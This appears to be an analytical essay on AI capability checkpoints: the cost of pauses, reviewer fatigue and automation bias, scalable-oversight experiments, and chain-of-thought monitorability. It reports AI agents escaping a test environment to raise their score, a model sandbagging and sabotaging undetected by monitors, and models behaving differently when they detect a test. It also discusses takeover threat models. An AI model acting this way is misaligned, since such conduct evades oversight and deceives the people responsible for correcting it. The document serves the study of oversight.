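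Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue. Yet its shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the six-week delay and the waiting period, according to TechTrenches. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Checkpoints also delay the benefits of better models for users. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for faster development largely because billions of people alive today would gain from medical advances, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. Amodei, who trained as a biologist and entered AI hoping to speed up medical research, also gives these benefits as a reason not to stop altogether. If a cure that AI helps to find arrives a few months later, some people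 who die in those months could have lived much longer.

This argument can favour some delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave great weight to the lives that advanced AI might extend, and still found that the best delay before launching superintelligence was often between a few months and several years. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, this length depends on the pace of safety research. Longer delays make sense when the pace is moderate, because the extra time substantially reduces the risk. If research is very fast, the risk soon falls and there is little need to wait, while if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the lives lost.

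### Faster progress after a stop

A company may recover some of the time it loses to a halt in training, because chips keep arriving and researchers keep finding better methods. With computing power growing by a factor of 2.8 a year, a company would have 18% more after a 60-day halt, so its next run could be larger or finish sooner.

Researchers call this build-up an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later only if two conditions hold: the limit ends suddenly or developers get around it, and progress can catch up with where it would otherwise have been. A long halt to all training could meet both conditions, but a 14-day wait during which training can continue creates much less overhang.

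Catching up after a stop shortens the overall delay but can also make the stop less useful for safety. The developer covers the same range of ability in fewer, larger steps, so people have less chance to notice a problem in between. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing and resuming too early may not add time to the critical period when AI becomes dangerous, and may even shorten it. Its author prefers limits that people can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap on computing power that rises at a controlled rate.

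### When a stop is worth its cost

A stop pays for itself if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than the time it is expected to cost:

p × q × L > W + (1 − p) × f × R

- p is the chance that the model has a serious fault.
- q is the detection rate, the chance that the review finds the fault.
- L is the loss averted by finding it, in days of progress.
- W is the wait, in days.
- f is the chance of a false alarm if the model has no serious fault.
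- R is the number of days lost to a false alarm.

The developer loses W at every stop but benefits only when there is a serious fault and reviewers find it. L should be net of repair time.

As an example with invented values, suppose p is 2%, q is 50%, L is 3,650 days (ten years of progress), f is 10% and R is 30 days. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.5 × 3,650 = 36.5 days. A 14-day stop is worthwhile because its expected delay is 14 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 30 = 16.9 days, but a 60-day stop is not, because its expected delay is 62.9 days. If reviewers find only 20% of serious faults, the benefit falls to 14.6 days and neither stop is worthwhile.

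With the other values unchanged, the 14-day stop is worthwhile only if the detection rate is at least 23%, and the 60-day stop only if it is at least 86%. Reviewers should find more faults in 60 days than in 14, so the detection rate may differ between the two stops. The extra 46 days are worthwhile only if they raise the rate by at least 63 percentage points, for example from 30% to 93%. Tired or hurried reviewers might not reach even 23%.

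A stop that is partly off the critical path is easier to justify, because W should be the delay it causes rather than its calendar length. If Gould and Bostock's 126 days came from six waits, as in Häggström's example, each 60-day wait would set progress back by 21 days. The total loss per wait would be 23.9 days, which would be worthwhile at a detection rate of 50%. Letting research continue on the old model makes a long review worthwhile, though it disappoints people who want a slowdown.

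Even so, the values of p and L matter more than the details of the wait. In the table, the detection rate is fixed at 50% and the full 14 or 60 days count as lost.

| Chance of a serious fault | Loss averted: 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Neither stop pays | Neither stop pays | Both pay |
| 2% | Neither stop pays | Only the 14-day stop pays | Both pay |
| 10% | Only the 14-day stop pays | Both pay | Both pay |

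Much of the argument about slowing AI is over these two numbers. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. Häggström considers extinction a likely result of the present course, so for him L is enormous and a 14-day wait is absurdly short. Barnett rejects the longtermist argument, which gives great weight to people who might live over the next billions of years. Counting those people makes L so large that almost any stop is worthwhile, even if a serious fault is very unlikely.

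Better records of past stops could narrow the ranges for W, f and R. They would help much less with estimating p and L, because no developer has yet lost control of a model in a way that set progress back by years. Across the table, the expected benefit of a stop ranges from less than one day to 1,825 days, while the time lost to it ranges only from 17 to 63 days.

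## Tired, hurried and habituated reviewers

The detection rate determines whether a stop is worthwhile, and it depends partly on the reviewers' state. Even a rested expert would miss some faults, but people also miss faults they are able to see. Their attention falls during long watches. They become slow to report things that rarely turn up, defer to automated advice, and approve too readily when a deadline is close. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, medicine and drug regulation, so some of it applies to AI reviews much better than the rest.

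### Long watches

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could work before they started to miss things. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes the pointer skipped a step, and the watcher had to report each skip. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that performance fell sharply after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of the session. A 30-minute break restored it completely. A telephone call during the watch also helped, but warning people to be on high alert did not.

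Later studies found the same decline in many other monotonous tasks. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes.

Psychologists still disagree about what changes in the watcher. It could be sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a real signal from the background, or the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Experiments in the 1960s supported both explanations. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, explain why the question is hard to settle. Watchers raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall, so growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. Watchers also sometimes stop paying attention altogether, and when researchers allowed for these lapses in one large dataset, the evidence for a loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate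 think several causes usually operate at once. The cause matters in practice because a watcher who has become too cautious needs a lower criterion, while one whose attention has lapsed needs a break.

Mackworth's finding that people miss more signals after half an hour of watching is more relevant to the staff who supply evidence for a capability checkpoint than to the experts who review it. Someone who follows alerts from a training run overnight, or reads several hundred agent transcripts in one sitting, is doing something close to Mackworth's task, and the committee never sees what they miss. The experts deliberate for days, talk to each other and can return to a doubtful point the next morning, so the half-hour figure doesn't indicate how long their review should last.

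### Rare faults

A competent developer will produce few models with serious faults, but people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The cause is clearer here than for long watches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from distractors about as well as when targets were common, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one. This shift in criterion was very large, at about 1.8 standard deviations, while the difference in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from zero. Radiologists and airport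 security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the least precise studies reported the largest effects, which often indicates publication bias. The paper also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met its criteria.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Mind wandering is hard to distinguish from caution, because someone who is daydreaming reports nothing and so looks like someone who has become very cautious about reporting a target.

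Feedback made the shift in criterion larger. People who learned after every trial whether they had been right were repeatedly shown that nothing was there. People reviewing AI systems seldom find out so quickly, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory, and it could even reverse. In some classification tasks without feedback, people broadened their definition of the rare category as examples became scarcer. Reviewers who never see a serious fault might therefore start treating trivial ones as serious, which would take extra time but is safer than overlooking serious faults.

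A high miss rate does more damage when the fault appears less often. Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of overlooking each sign of sabotage. If five transcripts each contain one sign and the misses are independent, the reader will overlook all five only about 0.2% of the time. The chance of missing the sabotage rises to 30% if only one transcript contains a sign. Rarity is therefore most dangerous with a fault that leaves a single trace, such as a tendency to misbehave only when an unusual opportunity arises.

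### Trust in automated advice

Developers increasingly use AI to summarize what other AI systems have done, and people then judge the summary. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices rely too heavily on automated aids, and that training and instructions do not prevent this. Newer experiments with medical AI show that the effect can be large.

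Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and gave wrong advice unusually often, so these are not error rates to expect in a hospital.

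*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the physicians who received unaltered recommendations.

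In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from real clinical notes which physicians had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the test did not measure whether they noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

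These findings apply to checkpoints better than the work on watches and rare targets does, because the participants were experts who weighed evidence and reached a judgement. The risk may be even greater for people reviewing AI systems. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to an automated answer the harder it was to verify. A radiologist can look at a mammogram again in a minute, but checking an automated verdict that a week of agent activity was harmless could take days. The same article reports that explanations from the system do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more, so developers cannot rely on them.

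### Deadlines

Of these comparisons, drug approval is the closest to a checkpoint, because experts review evidence for months and then decide whether to let a product go ahead. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in exchange for faster decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months.

That year the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved within two months of its deadline with all the others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that 14% of the 97 drugs approved near the deadline later had safety problems severe enough that they left the market or needed the most serious kind of warning label, compared with 3% of the other 216 drugs.

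The FDA objected that Carpenter's approval dates differed from its own and that it could not reproduce his numbers. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said that the deadlines were only guidelines and that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Carpenter then admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the FDA's records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, which narrowed the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold.

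Those percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs, so the difference of 10 percentage points has a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 18. The two sides also never agreed on what share of drugs were approved near the deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data fall in that group. The comparison also cannot show that haste caused the harm, because difficult drugs may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Carpenter said nobody could point to one drug and claim that two more months would have made the difference.

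A later study avoids some of these problems by looking at deadlines that no rule imposes. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges led to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), NBER's summary of an earlier version, reports that the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the disease and for priority status. They also found no sign that December's drugs were harder to review or that companies timed their applications to benefit. The US data alone covered 3,312 applications, far more than Carpenter had. Together the two studies make a fairly good case that hurried experts approve things they should have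 questioned.

The researchers suggest that haste leads regulators to approve drugs rather than refuse them because everyone can see how many they have approved, while the harm appears later. People who review AI systems are in a similar position, and most of them also work for the company that wants to launch the product. Even a waiting period can become a deadline if the company books customers or chips for the day after it ends.

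### When every checkpoint ends in approval

People can also become used to a fault without being tired or hurried. The best-known account of this is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a sociologist's study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found damage to such a ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. They concluded from their analysis that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recommended flying again. When the shuttle returned safely, they treated that as support for their analysis. When later flights brought worse damage, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

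Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers formally reviewed every flight beforehand, and each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it. Nobody needed to break a rule or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. On the eve of the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. They could not prove that cold would make the seal fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the decision to fly should have required proof that it was safe.

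The same could happen with a series of AI checkpoints. If 2% of models have a serious fault, a developer has about a two-in-three chance of passing 20 checkpoints without producing a faulty model. In that case, its reviewers would be right to approve all 20 even if they had stopped reading the evidence after the fifth, so nobody could tell from their perfect record whether they could catch the next fault.

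Twenty safe releases are also weaker evidence about the next release than they seem. If each had carried a 14% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all 20 went well. The next model is also more capable than the earlier ones, just as the last launch was colder than those before it, so it falls outside the conditions that produced the safe record.

Reviewers' standards can also drift. If they compare each model with its predecessor and accept 10% more deceptive behaviour each time, after ten models they will accept 2.6 times as much as at the start, though no single step looked large. A standard fixed in advance would expose the drift. But comparing a model with its predecessor can encourage caution too. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in the company's alignment tests.

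Vaughan's single case is weak evidence for a general law, especially since she chose it because it ended in disaster. An organisation that grew used to an oddity that really was harmless would not get a book-length study. Still, her study concerns expert committees that repeatedly decide whether to go ahead under commercial and political pressure, as reviewers at an AI company do.

### Too much to read

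Public evidence about workload inside AI companies is scarce. Until the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI often ran several model evaluations at once, which produced so much data so quickly that employees struggled to keep up, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Even alert staff will miss things when they cannot keep up with the evidence. However, there are no figures for how much went unread, and the report does not establish that the overload contributed to the break-in.

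Ordinary software teams have a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), a study that followed one company over time, describes how AI-written code outpaced the people who had to check it. If reviewers can read 100 changes a week and 200 arrive, after ten weeks either 1,000 changes are waiting or the reviewers have halved the time they spend on each.

Code review involves many small decisions, so it is more like approving an agent's actions one by one than like signing off at a checkpoint. It still matters to checkpoints because the tests, sandboxes and monitoring they rely on are software. If AI writes that software and nobody reads it carefully, a committee may approve a model based on tests that no person has checked.

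After the break-in, OpenAI added AI systems to monitor its agents. This is probably unavoidable with so many records to review. It reduces errors from records going unread but increases errors from people relying on automated advice.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer misses half of all serious faults. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both will miss a given fault 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If they have exactly the same blind spots, the pair will still miss 50% of faults. Two reviewers with complementary skills could miss fewer than 25%, because each would look where the other does not.

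Real teams probably fall in between. In the middle column of the table, 30% of faults are invisible to everyone on the team, perhaps because they all read the same incomplete report. Each reviewer independently misses about 29% of the rest, so the individual miss rate is again 50%.

| Reviewers | Missed if independent | Missed if 30% of faults are invisible to all | Missed if blind spots are identical |
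|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 32% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 30% | 50% |

Each extra reviewer halves the number of missed faults if the reviewers are independent. But when all of them would miss the same 30% of faults, a third and fourth reviewer add very little, and the developer would do better to give the second reviewer different evidence from the first.

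*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how much reviewers overlap in scientific peer review. In the study, 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 20.9% for two AIs. These figures cover the criticisms reviewers made, not the faults they missed, so they do not translate directly into the table. They do suggest that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person, and that a person and an AI make a good pair.

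Scientists in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a similar impression. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of them found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed with that.

The low overlap between human reviewers may not hold at an AI company. Journal referees usually work at different institutions and write their reports separately, but two members of a company's safety committee have read the same summary, sat through the same presentation and heard when the chief executive hopes to launch.

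### Remedies

Breaks have the firmest support of any remedy for tired watchers. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Working slowly is less useful. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people did not find more rare targets when Wolfe and colleagues forced them to search more slowly. A longer review should therefore be spread over more days, with time to follow up doubts, rather than use longer sittings. Holding fewer reviews would free time for each one, but the model would change more between them.

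**Planted faults.** Staff can slip a doctored transcript or a deliberately misaligned test model into the material under review. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having two people search together. The only one that worked was to include short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms, which at a checkpoint could mean weeks of unnecessary repair. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which examines planted targets as a remedy, describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn.

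Even if planting faults did not make reviewers more attentive, it would provide a way to measure their detection rate, which a run of approvals cannot do. A precise estimate requires many planted faults. If reviewers find 12 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, and if they find 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 70%. The estimate also covers only faults that somebody knew how to plant, and reviewers may do worse with new kinds.

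**Rotation and independent teams.** The evidence for rotation is indirect. A newcomer has not grown used to the system's faults, which is an advantage if Vaughan is right, but also knows less about the system. A developer could keep some experienced reviewers and replace the others in turn. The case for independent teams is stronger, if the teams work separately. The failure of paired searchers suggests that having two people do the same task together is not enough. OpenAI's proposed dissent report, whose writer must not have worked on the safety case, is closer to what the table recommends. It would be closer still if the writer came from outside the company and could see the raw test results.

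Setting written criteria before the results arrive makes it harder to shift the standard gradually. It can still happen, as it did when NASA revised its view of what satisfied its own written criteria. Reviewers should therefore compare every model with the original standard as well as with its predecessor, and anyone who wants an exception should have to defend it in writing. General appeals to be careful are probably worthless, given how little Mackworth's warnings achieved.

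In the Cato Institute research brief *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest two remedies for rushed drug approvals. Regulators could spread approvals evenly over the year, or put some from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before the final decision. An AI company could likewise have a fresh team re-examine any approval given in the last days before a planned launch. This kind of second review has not been tested even for drugs, but it would add little work because few approvals would come that late.

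**Automated sorting.** Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts show serious misbehaviour, and an automated sorter passes 500 transcripts to people, including 18 of the 20. The reviewers now have a twentieth of the reading, and serious cases make up 3.6% of it instead of 0.2%, so sorting relieves both overload and rarity. But nobody reads the other two serious cases. Checking a random 500 of the 9,500 rejected transcripts would turn up at least one of them only about 10% of the time. Planting known cases before the sorter runs is a better way to test how many serious cases it rejects.

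Reviewers also have to avoid deferring to the sorter's verdicts on the cases it passes on. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one way to help with this in a randomised trial. Its 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's score on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three models from different families rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A developer could copy this by using a rival's model to grade its own model's verdicts, but the traffic light is itself automated advice, and it will stay green if all the models make the same mistake.

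## Whether people can judge systems more capable than themselves

Rest breaks, planted faults and independent teams help reviewers catch faults they would recognise on sight. But even a rested, honest reviewer with no deadline may be unable to tell whether a more capable system's answer, plan or safety argument is sound.

How much a capability gap matters depends on what the reviewer has to check. Someone who could never find the factors of a huge number can confirm them by multiplying, and an engineer who could never have found a security flaw can confirm it by running the attack. A plan is harder to check because its effects may take years to appear and may depend on facts the reviewer doesn't know. A safety argument is harder still because it has to show that something is absent, and even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that a system is secure. Reviewers can therefore confirm what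 a model can do much more easily than what it will refrain from doing, and a sign-off depends on both.

Paul Christiano, who contributed to the first scaling policies, argued in 2022 that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research. Less than a month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that people cannot inspect the output of a much smarter system and foresee its consequences. Both can be right, because a proof or a program with clear tests can be much easier to check than to produce even if people cannot foresee the consequences of a smarter system's long plan.

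### The first-try argument

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky also gave a reason to doubt that safety tests can settle the matter. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers have to test a system where it can't do lasting harm, because it is still too weak or because they have isolated it.
2. The dangerous case is a system that could do lasting harm if it tried, for instance by taking control away from people.
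3. A system with no chance of success may behave well for that reason alone, so good behaviour in the test does not establish good behaviour once it has the chance.
4. If the developer is wrong about the dangerous case, nobody can correct the mistake and try again. The first try that counts has to succeed.

How much a clean test should reassure reviewers depends mostly on step 3. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model would do serious harm if it could get away with it. Let r be the chance that such a model gives itself away in the test, and assume that a safe model never fails. After a clean result:

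chance the model is dangerous = 0.2 × (1 − r) / (0.2 × (1 − r) + 0.8)

If r is 90%, the chance falls from 20% to 2.4%. If r is 10%, it falls only to 18%. For the most dangerous faults, Yudkowsky's argument implies that r is close to zero, in which case a clean test is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. Running more tests helps if the model might slip up in any of them, but not if it behaves well in all of them because none gives it an opportunity to misbehave.

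### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the first critical try has to succeed but argued that developers can learn beforehand. If capabilities grow gradually, each generation of systems gives them failures to study and methods to improve before mistakes become irreversible.

This works only if capability grows gradually compared with the spacing of the checkpoints, and if faults show up in weaker systems in some recognisable form. Developers can measure the growth, and the record is mixed. The perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen in small steps, but scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test went from almost nothing to more than 60% within six months. Even a steady fall in perplexity is little help to reviewers who don't know which ability comes next. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki stressed that it was not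 obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and said that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Yudkowsky went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that nobody at all had predicted it.

It is harder to establish whether faults appear early. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports Christiano, since the agents escaped their test environment well before any of them could have done irreparable damage, and OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards as a result. But those agents were trying to get a higher score, so the break-in was a poor test of how a model would behave if it could take over. A fault that appears only when a model has a real chance of overpowering its developers would not have appeared in July. The incident shows that some faults appear early, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that one fault does not.

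Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI provide some direct evidence on how well tests predict ordinary use. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Part of the gap probably arose because the models recognised the test and behaved differently. The sample was also small, and the researchers matched tests with real cases only approximately.

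OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that the models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. This is encouraging for Christiano's side, because a test can rank models correctly even when its absolute numbers are wrong. However, a sign-off usually depends on an absolute standard. Everyday use of a programming tool also gives a model no opportunity to seize control, so reviewers can't learn much from the comparison about the case Yudkowsky has in mind. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*, a Japanese summary of the company's post, OpenAI warns that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for a more capable one.

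On balance, the first-try argument shows that no number of passed checkpoints can prove the next one safe, though early checkpoints may still be useful.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers can study part of the problem now by having a weak AI system oversee a stronger one. They call the general aim scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the overseer's chance of success changes with the difference in ability between the two systems.

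"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" expresses ability as an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. The paper compares each system's general rating with its performance in four games that pit an overseer against a system it is trying to control. In Backdoor Code, for example, the overseer has to detect a flaw planted in a program. The other three are Debate, Wargames, and Mafia, a game of hidden identities.

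The next part of the study covers nested oversight, which is close to a mathematical version of Christiano's reply. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Smaller steps make each review easier, but every review in the chain has to succeed.

A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose n reviews together cover a gap of 400 points, and the task gives the overseer an advantage worth b points. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

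[1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − b) / 400))]^n

| Number of reviews | Success with no advantage (b = 0) | Success with a large advantage (b = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Splitting the capability gap between reviewers and AI systems into smaller steps helps only if overseeing a system is much easier than evading oversight. Even then, adding steps soon stops helping because each extra review is another chance to fail. Frequent checkpoints therefore cannot replace better review methods.

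For their own games, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for nested oversight across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the system under oversight is stronger. Debate did best, perhaps because a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, but it still failed almost half the time. The overseer failed nine times out of ten in Backdoor Code, which is the closest to work that AI companies already give their models.

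**Debate between models.** In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%.

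These judges lacked information, though, and a debater could supply it by quoting the story. A reviewer facing a more capable model may have all the relevant information and still not follow the reasoning. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into so many parts that its opponent knows one must be wrong but can't work out which. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed rules to prevent this, in which one debater splits up the claim and the other assigns a probability to each part without having to locate the error. They proved that an honest debater can then win without using vastly more computation than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Nobody knows how many real safety arguments are stable.

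*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has several weaker overseers jointly penalise an agent's actions, and the system adjusts its level of caution from experience. To hold violations at 10%, a rule of this kind can tighten the limits on actions nine times as much after a violation as it loosens them after a clean step, so the two balance when one step in ten is a violation. With that target, the observed violation rates were 9.7% on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and 10.9% on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that record harmful conduct.

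The weaker overseers did constrain a stronger, adversarial agent, which is good evidence that oversight can work despite a gap in ability. But the guarantee depends on finding out, after each step, exactly what happened. It also covers the long-run rate of violations, so the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. If the first violation is irreversible, it is too late to tighten the limits afterwards.

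### What the experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, the researchers can calculate a success rate because they already know the right answer or can score each action soon afterwards. At a checkpoint, nobody knows whether the model would betray its developer next year.

The researchers also assign the strong system its role. A model told to hide a backdoor may try less hard, or in different ways, than one with aims of its own. The systems in these experiments were far from superhuman, so applying the results to superintelligence requires extrapolating well beyond the data.

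Some of what these experiments leave out would help the overseer. A developer can rerun a model thousands of times, change its memories, inspect its internal activity and cut off its internet access, while the overseer in a short game usually can't do any of these things. Real reviewers can also refuse to decide, while many experimental judges have to choose an answer. The low success rates for overseers in Engels and colleagues' games therefore don't predict how often a checkpoint would fail, but they are a good reason not to assume that a slightly weaker, trusted model can approve its successor unaided.

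### Astra became harder to monitor

Reviewers and their software can check a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but this became less reliable with Astra. Astra's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested Astra both in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where the company pushed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that even in ordinary conditions, Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information when the model misbehaved. It also reports that in adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no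 sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks the danger may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning.

In the same document, OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Lower monitorability makes that comparison harder to interpret, because when flags depend on what a model writes, fewer flags could mean either better behaviour or monitors missing more misbehaviour. If monitors hypothetically caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. However, OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra.

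Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning is likely to keep getting harder. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two indirect measures. One is how much a model can do without writing down reasoning that people could check. The other is how well it can control what it writes, which would let it produce harmless text while doing something else. Lower perplexity and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while RL and training on model-generated data could increase control over the text. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and wants every leading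 developer to publish its own figures.

Astra is a looped transformer, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Such a model passes information through some of its layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because rivals might extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

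### Why OpenAI would start with monitorability

OpenAI's November proposal would make monitorability the focus of the first shared threshold. Good alignment alone would not be enough, because OpenAI thinks people might be unable to control even a well-aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Monitorability also supports much of the other evidence, because reviewers who can follow what a model is doing may notice faults that no test was designed to find, and can check whether a good score came from good conduct.

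Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve, and doubts that AI-assisted safety work will keep up if pretraining accelerates as much as it could. A threshold set now would require a replacement for the present monitors while they still work reasonably well.

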